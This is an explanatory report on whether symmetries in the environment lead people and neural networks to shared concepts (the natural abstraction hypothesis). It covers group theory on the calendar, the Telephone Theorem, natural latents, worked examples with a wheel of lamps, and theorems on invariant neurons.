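# Natural abstractions from symmetry: whether symmetries in the environment lead learning systems to shared concepts, and what that means for interpreting neural networks

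## Symmetry, abstraction and the claim that connects them

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, people, animals and artificial neural networks will end up with roughly the same high-level concepts despite their differences, because the world they all learn about favours those concepts over others. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), developed the hypothesis in a long series of online essays. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. A natural abstraction is one that many different learners would adopt because of how the world is structured.

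Whether AI systems form the same concepts as people matters for understanding those systems from the inside. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure tunes on examples. Nobody writes its concepts in by hand. If a network still forms a concept of "tree" close to the human one, people know what to look for inside it. They may not recognise concepts that differ from their own. Symmetry is one proposed reason to expect networks to form concepts close to human ones.

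### The hypothesis in three parts

Abstraction is possible only if the world allows short summaries. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each with its own position and velocity, yet an engineer can work out how hard the air will push on a piston from just its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas. The survey *Natural Abstractions* makes the same point with a computer. One can ignore the electrons and track only voltages, then ignore the voltages and treat the chip as idealised logic, and still predict most of what the program will do. Researchers call such summaries low-dimensional, meaning they consist of few numbers.

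*Natural Abstractions* bases its argument that many learners must find the same summaries on what a creature needs to predict. A mouse fleeing a cat gains nothing by tracking the cat's individual hairs, because noise swamps their effects long before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction of movement do affect the mouse, and they would matter just as much to other animals with different goals. But learners could still settle on different short summaries. One might track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives an endless family of slightly different summaries, all of them compact. Learners share concepts only if they settle on the same few members of that family.

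The remaining part is that people use these summaries too. In Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides, Wentworth's claim covers "most human concepts" and not all of them. That leaves room for concepts that owe more to human instinct or history than to the structure of the world. It also makes the claim hard to refute, since no single human concept without a counterpart in machines would count against it. (A later formal version of the idea is the natural latent, a variable that explains all the dependence between the parts of a system and that one can also read off from the parts separately.)

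### Where symmetry comes in

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some stated property unchanged. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an apple, which is still an apple on a table or in a bag, upright or on its side. Whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on which property is stated, since moving the apple leaves it an apple but changes its distance from the door.

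*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, a short post labeled as brainstorming, connects symmetry to natural abstractions. It is hard to say which information about a flower stays fixed over time, but easier to list changes that leave the flower recognizable, such as moving it, viewing it from another angle, letting it wilt, or even replacing all its molecules. The concept "flower" is then whatever stays the same under all such changes.

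A learner that ignores such differences saves much effort. The May 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* estimates that an atomically precise description of an apple has about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, while describing the apple as a single object takes only a handful of variables, such as position and momentum. It attributes this saving to approximate symmetries of the world. The thesis connecting symmetry to shared concepts is that if every learner faces the same symmetries and gains by exploiting them, every learner may arrive at the same summaries.

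### Groups and orbits on the calendar

Mathematics has an exact language for symmetry, which we can introduce with the calendar. We can place the twelve months evenly around a circle and number them from 0 (January) to 11 (December). A shift by one moves every month forward one place. Repeating it gives shifts by two, three and so on, until a shift by twelve returns every month to its starting place.

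The twelve different shifts, counting the shift by zero, form a group. A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two members gives another member, one member changes nothing, and each member has an inverse that cancels it. Combining must also be associative, which means that in a chain of three, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. A shift by five followed by a shift by nine is a shift by two, because fourteen months is a year and two months. The inverse of a shift by five is a shift by seven. Mathematicians call this group the cyclic group of order twelve.

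The orbit of an item is everything that the group's transformations can turn it into. Under all twelve shifts, January's orbit is the whole year. Under the smaller group of shifts by zero, three, six and nine months, January's orbit is January, April, July and October, and the year divides into three such orbits.

A function $f$ is invariant if transforming its input does not change its output: $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ and every input $x$. For example, the gap between two months is invariant when both shift by the same amount, so February to May is three months and so is June to September. The length of a month in days is not invariant, because February is shorter than the other months.

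A function is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a matching way: $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$. The function that takes a month and returns the month three months later is equivariant, because shifting the input by one month shifts the output by one month. The rule that places each month on the circle is also equivariant, because each step through the calendar turns the point by 30 degrees.

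Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, point out that invariant functions delete information. If $f$ is invariant, $f(x)$ alone is not enough to tell $x$ from the other members of its orbit. An invariant summary is therefore an abstraction in the sense above, because it keeps the orbit and discards the position within it. An equivariant encoding can keep all the information, including the position, and represent the position so that the transformation acts on it in a simple way.

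Discussions of symmetry and concepts can easily confuse invariance with equivariance. The flower is an example of invariance, while a circle of months inside a network is an example of equivariance. The circle must be equivariant because a network that discarded all the information that changes when the months are shifted could not tell January from June.

### Irreps, and two meanings of "representation"

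Networks work with lists of numbers, so it helps to know all the ways a group can act on such lists. Each shift needs a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list into another, and the matrices have to combine as the shifts do. Applying the matrix for a five-month shift and then the matrix for a nine-month shift must give the same result as applying the matrix for a two-month shift, because moving 14 months around the calendar lands on the same month as moving two.

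One solution is to let a shift by one month rotate a plane by 30 degrees. Rotations by 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees also work. A shift by one month could also flip the sign of a single number, which separates the even-numbered months from the odd, or leave the number unchanged. These seven actions are the irreps (irreducible representations) of the twelve shifts over the real numbers. None of them splits into smaller pieces, and every linear action of the group is built from copies of them. As the months go by, each coordinate of a rotating point traces one of the calendar's Fourier waves, a sine or cosine wave with one cycle a year for the 30-degree rotation and two for the 60-degree one.

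*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) uses complex numbers, which split each of the five planes into two one-dimensional pieces and bring the count to twelve. This splitting depends on the order of shifts not mattering. Order does matter if the group also contains a reflection that runs the calendar backwards from January, so that February and December change places. Shifting forward one month and then reflecting takes January to December, while reflecting first and then shifting takes it to February. Some irreps of this larger group consist of two-by-two matrices that can't be reduced to single numbers, even complex ones.

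The word "representation" has two meanings in this area. In mathematics, a representation of a group is a system of matrices like the ones above. In machine learning, a representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. Papers often use both senses, and Marchetti and colleagues do so within a single introduction. From here on, this report uses "representation" only for the network's activity and "irrep" for the mathematical building block.

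### Why distance round a circle produces waves

Suppose a twelve-by-twelve matrix records how strongly each pair of months is associated. If the strength depends only on how far apart the months are in the yearly cycle, the matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Sine and cosine waves serve as the eigenvectors of this matrix, whatever the strengths are.

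Four points are enough to see it. Take January, April, July and October, and write $c_0$ for the strength of a month with itself, $c_1$ for neighbours and $c_2$ for opposites:

$$
C = \begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_1 & c_2 & c_1 \\ c_1 & c_0 & c_1 & c_2 \\ c_2 & c_1 & c_0 & c_1 \\ c_1 & c_2 & c_1 & c_0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Multiply $C$ by one cycle of a cosine wave, which at these four points is $(1, 0, -1, 0)$. The first row gives $c_0 - c_2$. The second gives $c_1 - c_1 = 0$, the third gives $c_2 - c_0$, and the fourth gives zero again. The result is the original list times $c_0 - c_2$. The other waves work out the same way:

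| Wave | Values at Jan, Apr, Jul, Oct | Eigenvalue | If $c_0, c_1, c_2$ are 4, 2, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | $c_0 + 2c_1 + c_2$ | 9 |
| Cosine | 1, 0, −1, 0 | $c_0 - c_2$ | 3 |
| Sine | 0, 1, 0, −1 | $c_0 - c_2$ | 3 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | $c_0 - 2c_1 + c_2$ | 1 |

The eigenvalue repeats because every entry of $C$ depends only on distance. This means that shifting a list by one place and then multiplying by $C$ gives the same answer as multiplying first and then shifting. So if $C$ rescales a wave by some factor, it rescales the shifted wave by the same factor. Shifting the cosine gives the sine, so the two share an eigenvalue. Shifting the constant wave leaves it unchanged, and shifting the alternating wave only reverses its sign, so neither shift produces a second independent wave with the same eigenvalue.

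That pair places the months on a circle. A common way to plot a matrix of this kind is to give each item one coordinate per leading eigenvector, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue. With the cosine and sine as coordinates, before scaling, January is at $(1, 0)$, April at $(0, 1)$, July at $(-1, 0)$ and October at $(0, -1)$. The four points stay on a circle after scaling because the two eigenvalues are equal; unequal eigenvalues would put them on an ellipse.

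Symmetry fixes the shapes of the waves, but which one stands out most depends on the strengths. Analysts usually subtract the average first, which removes the constant wave. The circle then stands out most only if $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$, meaning neighbouring months go together more strongly than opposite ones. If $c_2$ is larger, the alternating wave dominates, separating January and July from April and October.

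Because the cosine and sine have equal eigenvalues, any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span are also eigenvectors. The matrix therefore determines the plane but not the axes within it. Two networks could represent the same circle of months, rotated by different amounts, and have no coordinates in common.

For all twelve months, let $c_d$ be the strength at a shift of $d$ places, with $c_d = c_{12-d}$ because distance ignores direction. The wave with $k$ cycles a year has the eigenvalue

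$$
\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} c_d \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{12}\right).
$$

There is one wave for $k = 0$, one for $k = 6$, and a sine and cosine pair for each $k$ from 1 to 5. These seven values of $k$ correspond one-to-one with the seven irreps.

### Five links in the argument

Getting from "the calendar has a symmetry" to "people and machines share a concept of the year" takes five separate claims:

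1. The environment has a symmetry.
2. The symmetry shows in the data from which a network learns.
3. Training makes the network encode the symmetry.
4. Different networks encode it in the same way.
5. People can recognise the result.

Any of these can fail on its own. The calendar's symmetry, for example, is only approximate, because harvests and holidays fall in particular months. One has to study the environment to establish that it has a symmetry, because measurements of a network can't show this.

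Data can lose a symmetry that the world has. Higgins and colleagues (2018) distinguish the states of a world, the observations that some process generates from those states, and the representation that a model computes from the observations. Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around, where an object moves and its colour changes around a circle of hues. This world is perfectly symmetric, but a camera covering only the left half of the grid would record data without that symmetry. Text can also lose a symmetry. The months form a regular cycle, but English spells May like a common verb, so a word count that ignores capital letters treats it differently from the other eleven. Counting words can test whether text keeps a symmetry, without a neural network. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted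 words in Wikipedia and found that how often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. Their explanation of the circles in language models starts from this finding.

A network can also learn from symmetric data while encoding only some of the symmetry, or none of it. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues report that models built to separate the factors of variation in images often lose a symmetry's cyclical aspect while preserving much of the rest of the group structure. For example, a model might represent a circle of hues as a line with two ends. The evidence on whether networks encode the symmetries in their data comes from theorems about networks and from experiments in which the researchers chose the group and so know what the network should have found.

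Networks that all encode a symmetry may still encode it differently. Some differences are harmless, as when two networks represent the symmetry as a circle but one circle is rotated relative to the other. Others are more serious. In the grid world of Higgins and colleagues, the group of movements and colour changes may also split into parts that mix colour with position. Nothing in the abstract group marks the split that people find natural, so a network with mixed coordinates could respect every symmetry and still disagree with one that kept colour and position apart. Testing this link means comparing separately trained networks, and *Natural Abstractions* describes the results as mixed. Researchers can often align the internal representations of two networks, yet separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently to new tasks. Agreement between networks would not settle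 the earlier links either. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that similar systems may agree because of the pressures they share rather than because the abstraction is a feature of the world.

A representation can respect a symmetry without being recognisable to people. The irrep with five cycles a year respects the calendar's symmetry as well as the one with a single cycle. It also puts the twelve months on a circle when plotted, but each month lands 150 degrees from the one before, so January's nearest neighbours are June and August. An observer who knows the rule can quickly put the months back in order, but one who doesn't will see twelve dots in no sensible order. A test of whether people recognise the structure therefore has to fix what the observer knows beforehand. A researcher who picks out the twelve month names, plots them and finds the expected circle has not yet carried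 out such a test.

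## Arguments that symmetries produce abstractions

A gas in a closed box illustrates most of the argument from symmetry to abstraction. Its molecules collide chaotically, so a record of their positions soon becomes useless for prediction. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay constant, and only these few numbers help predict the gas's distant future. In physics, constants like these often correspond to symmetries. Energy, for example, stays constant because the laws of motion don't change over time.

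*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* extends this pattern to abstraction in general, in five steps of very different strength:

| Step | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| Telephone Theorem: over a long chain of noisy steps, only perfectly conserved information lasts | Proved, in the limit of infinitely many steps |
| Maximum entropy: everything else becomes as random as the conserved quantities allow | Heuristic argument |
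| Sufficient statistics: in a maximum-entropy distribution, a few numbers summarise all the data | Standard mathematics |
| Every such summary reflects conserved quantities in the system behind the data | Conjecture |
| Noether's theorem: conserved quantities correspond to symmetries | Proved in classical mechanics, with a weaker version for random processes; otherwise an analogy |

### What lasts over a distance

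In the game of Telephone, people whisper a message down a line, each repeating what they think they heard. Wentworth's essay *The Telephone Theorem* treats the physical world the same way. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air. Call the original message $M_0$ and the later ones $M_1$, $M_2$ and so on. They form a Markov chain, meaning each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information $I(M_0; M_n)$ measures, in bits, how much the $n$-th message reveals about the original. It can't rise along the chain, because no message can recover information about the original that the previous one lost, and it can't fall below zero. So it levels off, and each step after that passes on almost all the remaining information.

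Leon Lang, who contributed to *Natural Abstractions*, worked out exactly what a lossless step requires in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. The information $I(M_0; M_n)$ equals $I(M_0; M_{n+1})$ if and only if there are functions $f_n$ and $f_{n+1}$ with

$$
f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1},
$$

where each function keeps everything that its message reveals about $M_0$. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. The length of the whispered message would be one, if every player passed it on faithfully. The energy of the gas is another.

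The equality may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Every cut adds a small random error, so no piece exactly matches its parent. But with more pieces in each generation, more of the new errors cancel, so the average length changes less and less. After infinitely many generations, the pieces still carry as much information about the original length as a single noisy measurement of it.

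The theorem is weaker than the examples suggest. Its proof takes $f_n$ to be the whole probability distribution of $M_0$ given $M_n$, which trivially contains everything $M_n$ reveals about $M_0$. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Lang summarised the rest as the fact that one can't keep losing information for ever. The proof doesn't show that $f_n$ is a short list of familiar quantities like temperature and volume. The infinite limit also fits everyday concepts poorly. *Natural Abstractions* points out that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but is lost in noise by the time one reaches another galaxy.

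### Maximum entropy and sufficient statistics

The entropy of a distribution measures how uncertain its outcome is. A maximum-entropy distribution is the most uncertain one that satisfies given constraints. For example, if the only constraint on a gas is its average energy, the probability of each microscopic state falls exponentially with that state's energy.

Wentworth's *Maxent and Abstractions* argues that such distributions should appear at the far end of a Telephone chain. Each step mixes probabilities, which can't reduce entropy measured relative to the prior distribution. Conserved quantities stay fixed, so one would expect the entropy of everything else to keep rising until it reaches the maximum they allow. The argument doesn't establish this, since a chain that only shuffles its states by a fixed rule never raises entropy. Wentworth calls the argument hand-wavy, though he has checked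 the result by computer on small systems.

A second attempt used a theorem about sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about their source. For a hundred tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. Maximum-entropy distributions with constraints on averages have the form

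$$
P(x \mid \theta) = \frac{h(x)\, e^{\theta \cdot T(x)}}{Z(\theta)},
$$

where $\theta$ describes the source, $h$ does not depend on it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Mathematicians call these exponential families. The data and the source meet only in the product $\theta \cdot T(x)$, so $T(x)$ is sufficient. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem runs roughly the other way: under some conditions, a sufficient statistic that stays small as the data grow forces the distribution into this form. Wentworth extended the theorem to networks of variables in which each interacts with only a few others, and hoped to derive maximum entropy for abstractions from it. According to *Natural Abstractions*, his proof of the connection turned out to be wrong, and he put the chance that the whole statement is false at 80 per cent.

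The next step, from sufficient statistics to conserved quantities, has a more basic difficulty. A quantity is conserved if it stays the same while a system changes over time, so turning a sufficient statistic into a conserved quantity requires specifying how the system changes. For example, the number of heads in a hundred coin tosses is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias, but a finished list of tosses doesn't change over time.

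### Noether's theorem for random processes

In classical mechanics, Emmy Noether's original theorem implies that a system's energy is constant if its laws stay the same under a shift in time, and that its momentum is constant if they stay the same under a shift in space. *Abstraction As Symmetry* acknowledges that the theorem is specific to mechanics but supposes that something similar holds in general.

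Baez and Fong (2012), in *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes*, proved a version for systems that change at random. A Markov process, as *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012) explains in plain English, is a system that hops from state to state with probabilities that depend only on where it is now. Put the hopping rates into a matrix $W$. An observable $O$ assigns a number to each state, and one can write it as a matrix with those numbers on the diagonal. For a process with finitely many states, three conditions are equivalent:

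- $O$ commutes with the dynamics: $OW = WO$.
- The averages of $O$ and of $O^2$ both stay constant, whatever the starting distribution.
- $O$ has the same value in any two states that a series of possible hops connects, in whichever direction the hops run.

A constant average of $O$ alone is not enough. Baez and Fong give an example with three states, where $O$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The process leaves the middle state for either end at equal rates and then stays there. If it starts in the middle, the average remains 1, but the spread grows, and the starting value does not determine the final one.

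The hops divide the states into groups, with no hops between groups, and a conserved quantity has the same value for every state in a group.

In this theorem, "symmetry" means only that $OW = WO$, which is different from the symmetry of a flower that someone can move or turn. A wheel with four lamps round its rim, each on or off, has sixteen states and shows the difference. Suppose that at each step someone picks a lamp at random and resets it by tossing a coin. This rule treats all four positions alike, so turning the wheel is a symmetry of the dynamics, but any state can eventually become any other, so nothing is conserved. Suppose instead that someone tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to turn the wheel by one place or leave it alone. Each state can then become only its own rotations, so the pattern of lamps, ignoring where it starts, is conserved. A random process can therefore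 respect a transformation without conserving anything, and the pattern is conserved in the second case because the steps themselves are rotations.

The wheel also shows a difference between the Telephone Theorem and Noether's. Suppose the wheel turns by one place at every step. Under Baez and Fong's theorem, which also covers discrete steps, the pattern is still the only conserved quantity. But anyone who has counted the steps can turn the wheel back and recover all four digits. The Telephone Theorem allows for this because its functions $f_n$ may change from step to step, whereas a conserved quantity must be the same function throughout.

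### Resampling as the missing dynamics

In a comment on *Abstraction As Symmetry*, Wentworth wrote that this idea was one of those behind his own approach, which came together a month or two after he read Baez and Fong's paper. He explained that conserved quantities of a Markov process correspond to eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, and that one can search for them by looking for operators that commute with the transition matrix. The hard part was finding dynamics whose conserved quantities would be the natural abstractions.

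*Abstractions as Redundant Information* constructs the dynamics from the probability distribution itself. The procedure discards the value of one variable in a collection and draws a new value from that variable's distribution given all the others. It then does the same to another variable, and so on for a long time. Statisticians already use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. Information survives if it can be recovered from the remaining variables each time, and is otherwise lost. For example, a gear's rotation speed survives because it can be recovered from every small patch of metal, while the jiggling of a single atom is lost.

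The smallest example is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, we can discard either one and redraw it from the other any number of times without losing the original value. If the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a hundred redraws erase almost all information about that value.

Most real cases fall between these. For example, if we measure a stick's length $n$ times, each with an error of about $\sigma$, then every round of redrawing shifts the length by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and $t$ rounds shift it by about $\sigma\sqrt{t/n}$. With a million measurements the length barely moves in a thousand rounds, but it eventually drifts far from where it started. Whether such a quantity counts as conserved depends on which we take to infinity first, the number of measurements or the number of rounds. Wentworth says he aimed for a physicist's level of rigour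 and expects the proofs to contain subtle errors.

### Orbits as abstractions

Another line of work starts from groups and doesn't rely on dynamics. In *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction*, Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018) define an abstraction as a partition of a set of items into classes whose members count as the same. A group of transformations of the items produces a partition because every item belongs to exactly one orbit, the set of items that the transformations can turn it into. For example, if the transformations slide and rotate polygons, each class contains congruent polygons. Allowing changes of size as well produces a coarser partition, in which each class contains similar polygons.

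The four turns of the wheel sort its sixteen strings into six orbits:

| Orbit | Number of strings | Chance, if all strings are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 0101 and its rotation | 2 | 1/8 |
| 0001 and its rotations | 4 | 1/4 |
| 0011 and its rotations | 4 | 1/4 |
| 0111 and its rotations | 4 | 1/4 |

Yu and colleagues proved that a larger group always gives a partition that is at least as coarse. The wheel has ten classes under half-turns alone, six under all four turns, and four if we also allow switching all the lamps at once to their opposite states. If we instead allow rearranging the lamps in any order, only the number of lit lamps matters, so there are five classes. This partition separates 0001 from 0111 and merges 0011 with 0101, while the partition from turning and switching merges the first pair and separates the second. Neither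 is an abstraction of the other, so the hierarchy branches. Combining both groups gives three classes: all lamps alike, one lamp different from the rest, and two lit lamps. This agrees with another of their theorems, which states that the combined group yields the finest partition that is coarser than both.

In the journal version, Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2023) list uses of the approach, including learning music theory from scores and chemical laws from molecules. In its basic form, though, the method works without data. Someone chooses the transformations, and these determine the abstractions. The method shows how a symmetry could define a concept, but not why a learner would adopt it.

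### Two conditions for a natural latent

A reason to adopt it could come from prediction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once one knows $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $\Lambda$ explains all the dependence between them.
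- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. A thermometer in either region can measure it, and once the temperature is known, knowing the molecules in one region gives no further information about those in the other.

Their main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Intuitively, anything that can be determined from each observation alone must be information they share, and the mediator captures all the information they share. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the observations and the largest that can be determined from each one. Two natural latents for the same pair of observations must therefore determine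 each other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling.

If Alice knows only that Bob's latent satisfies mediation, she can be sure that hers is a function of his exactly when hers is natural. She needs redundancy because Bob's latent might be $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself, and hers must be a function of either. These results still hold when there are small errors in the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser kind, the stochastic natural latent, where any two of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\Lambda$ are independent given the third. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* aimed to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a natural latent that each observation approximately determines. The first proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

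Wentworth and Lorell suggest but do not prove that learners adopt natural latents. They argue that a system with limited capacity should favour the smallest sufficient variable, and that a system that must cope with missing inputs should favour a redundant variable. The translation they guarantee may also be impractical. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the original information, but in a form that nobody can use.

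### Testing orbits on the wheel

The calculation below uses the wheel of lamps to test whether orbits meet these two conditions. It is original to this report, and readers can check it by counting.

Let all sixteen strings be equally likely. Two cameras photograph the wheel, and before each photograph someone turns it by a random number of places, with all four turns equally likely and the two turns independent. Either photograph shows which orbit the string belongs to, so redundancy holds. Given the orbit, each photograph is equally likely to show any of its members, whatever the other one shows, so mediation holds too. The orbit is therefore an exact natural latent. The information that the photographs share is the entropy of the orbit:

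$$
2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} \cdot 4 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 3 \;+\; 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2 \;=\; 2.375 \text{ bits}.
$$

Of the 4 bits in a string, 1.625 give its position within its orbit, and the two views share none of this information. The same reasoning works for any finite group, provided that independent, uniformly random transformations produce the two views.

Now suppose the second photograph shows the wheel either in the same position as the first or one place further on, with equal chance. Redundancy still holds, but mediation fails. In the three orbits with four members, the first photograph narrows the second from four possibilities to two, which is 1 bit of information. In the other orbits it gives no information beyond the orbit itself, because 0101 and its rotation remain equally likely and the other two orbits contain only one string each. The four-member orbits come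 up three-quarters of the time, so the orbit leaves an average of 0.75 bits of dependence between the photographs unexplained.

The orbit is not an exact natural latent, and no other summary can be one either. A natural latent must determine everything that both photographs reveal with certainty. They both reveal the orbit but nothing finer, because small turns connect all the members of an orbit. Any exact natural latent would therefore have to be the orbit itself.

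If the wheel makes several such random steps between the photographs, the problem fades:

| Steps between photographs | Shared information (bits) | Part the orbit leaves unexplained (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.125 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2.517 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 2.446 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 2.376 | 0.001 |

This is a simple case of the Telephone Theorem. Position matters over short distances, but over long distances only information about the orbit remains. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a Markov chain with separate timescales, in which one part of the state stays stable while the rest is randomized. A learner that predicts the next frame of a video is in the one-step case, so it needs an object's position as well as its identity. A learner that matches photographs taken on different days has more reason to keep only the identity. Two learners that face the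 same symmetry in the same world can therefore have good reasons to keep different summaries.

### Too many symmetries

A uniform distribution over $N$ items is unchanged by any of the $N!$ relabellings of the items. For the sixteen strings, that gives about 21 trillion symmetries, only four of which are turns of the wheel. The full set merges all the strings into one class, which leaves a summary with no content. Smaller groups can produce any other partition. Yu and colleagues proved that *every* partition consists of the orbits of some group, such as the one generated by swaps within each class. Sixteen items have more than ten billion partitions, and the claim that abstractions come from symmetries excludes none of them unless something else determines which group to use.

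People often choose which transformations to consider. Yu and colleagues restrict their search to convenient families of transformations, such as those that preserve straight lines, or start from a few that the user supplies. Machine-learning engineers similarly choose the distortions when they train a network to give similar outputs for an image and a cropped or rotated copy. *Abstraction As Symmetry* suggests that a sufficiently general learner might treat two inputs as similar whenever a "low-dimensional" reversible transformation connects them, but says it's unclear what "low-dimensional" means here. A rotation is simple when described in coordinates, but far from simple for a system that receives an image as a long list of pixels.

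A better answer is to ask what else the learner has to predict. In the example of two photographs with independent random turns, we can relabel the strings in the first photograph and leave the second alone. Of the 21 trillion relabellings, only 27,648 leave the joint probabilities unchanged. These are the ones that move strings only within their orbits ($1! \cdot 1! \cdot 2! \cdot 4! \cdot 4! \cdot 4!$), so they give the same six classes as the four turns. In general, if transforming $X_1$ alone never changes the joint probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$, then the orbit of $X_1$ contains all the information $X_1$ has about $X_2$, and a learner that cares only about $X_2$ can discard the rest without predicting $X_2$ any worse.

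This answers the objection, but only by letting the prediction task do the selecting. One could find the six classes without mentioning groups, by putting together all strings that lead to the same predictions. The group adds a short description of the whole structure, "turn by one place", and a learner that grasped it could apply it to wheels it had never seen.

We also have to choose the variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of two particles on a line, either both on the left or both on the right. Their positions share information about which side they are on, but their centre of mass and the distance between them, which physicists use just as readily, share none. For many physical objects the choice is obvious, such as regions far apart in space or moments far apart in time, but no theorem yet guarantees an obvious choice in general.

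### Broken symmetries

A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A reader who ignored all rotations couldn't tell them apart, so the concept of "6", unlike that of most shapes on a page, can't be invariant under all rotations. Small tilts leave a 6 recognisable, but they don't form a group, because enough of them in a row add up to a half-turn. Treating every small tilt as equivalent therefore puts 6 and 9 in the same orbit. The usual solution is an equivariant encoding, which keeps the angle needed to tell 6 from 9 but is a less compact summary.

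Phases of matter pose a deeper problem. In a magnet, each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbours, and the laws are the same for up and down, so reversing all the atoms at once is a symmetry. Below a certain temperature, most of the atoms still settle on one direction, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. Any large enough chunk of the magnet reveals this direction, and given the direction, distant chunks are approximately independent, so the direction is an approximate natural latent. But the orbit under reversal contains both directions, so an abstraction that kept only the orbit would lose the information that the chunks share.

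Commenters under *Abstraction As Symmetry* argued that such cases are the rule. Permanent conservation laws cover few of the properties that people have words for. The colour of a material, for example, stays the same only while the material doesn't melt or otherwise change phase. One commenter called such properties "conditionally conserved" and guessed that they are the only information accessible at a distance, but had not managed to prove it.

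The two-photograph test explains what goes wrong with the magnet. Reversing every atom together is a symmetry, but reversing only one chunk breaks the match between chunks, so it is not a symmetry. Similarly, exchanging heads and tails on both the coin and its written record leaves the probabilities unchanged, but exchanging them on the coin alone makes the record wrong. A symmetry justifies discarding information about one part of the world only if it can act on that part alone. If it has to act on everything at once, the position within the orbit may be the very information that the parts share.

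The calendar has this joint kind of symmetry, because the interval between two months stays the same only if both shift by the same amount. So the symmetry gives a learner no reason to merge the twelve months into one class, and a learner that predicts which months appear together has to track where each falls in the year.

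## Theorems on what invariance does to a network's weights

Suppose a network's output stays exactly the same however the input is shifted or rotated. Marchetti and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of network, this invariance alone, however it arose, nearly determines the weights, because each unit must hold one of the symmetry group's irreps. Networks invariant to the same group would then share the same irreps even if their training data and initial weights differed, and anyone who knew the group could work out beforehand what to look for.

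### One neuron on the calendar

A neuron takes twelve numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{11}$, such as the rainfall in each month, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs the absolute value of the sum, $|w \cdot x|$. The weights and inputs may be complex. Suppose that, for all inputs, the output stays the same when every value moves forward one month, with December's value moving to January.

Moving the inputs one way has the same effect as moving the weights the other way. So if $w^+$ is the list of weights moved by one place, with $w^+_m = w_{m+1}$, then $|w^+ \cdot x| = |w \cdot x|$ for every $x$. The rest takes three steps:

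1. Any input that makes $w \cdot x$ zero also makes $w^+ \cdot x$ zero, and the other way round. Two nonzero lists with this property must be multiples of each other, so $w^+ = \rho w$ for some number $\rho$.
2. The two totals always have the same size, so $|\rho| = 1$. Such a number is a phase: multiplying by it turns a complex number through an angle without changing its size.
3. Twelve moves bring the weights back to where they started, so $\rho^{12} = 1$. This leaves $\rho = e^{2\pi i k/12}$ for some whole number $k$ from 0 to 11.

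Each weight is $\rho$ times the one before it, which gives

$$
w_m = w_0\, e^{2\pi i k m/12}.
$$

This is a Fourier wave with $k$ cycles a year. With $k = 1$, the neuron measures how strongly the rainfall follows a yearly cycle and ignores which month is wettest. The total $w \cdot x$ still contains the timing, as an angle that turns by 30 degrees when the rainfall shifts by a month. So the weights produce an equivariant quantity, and the neuron gets an invariant one by taking its magnitude.

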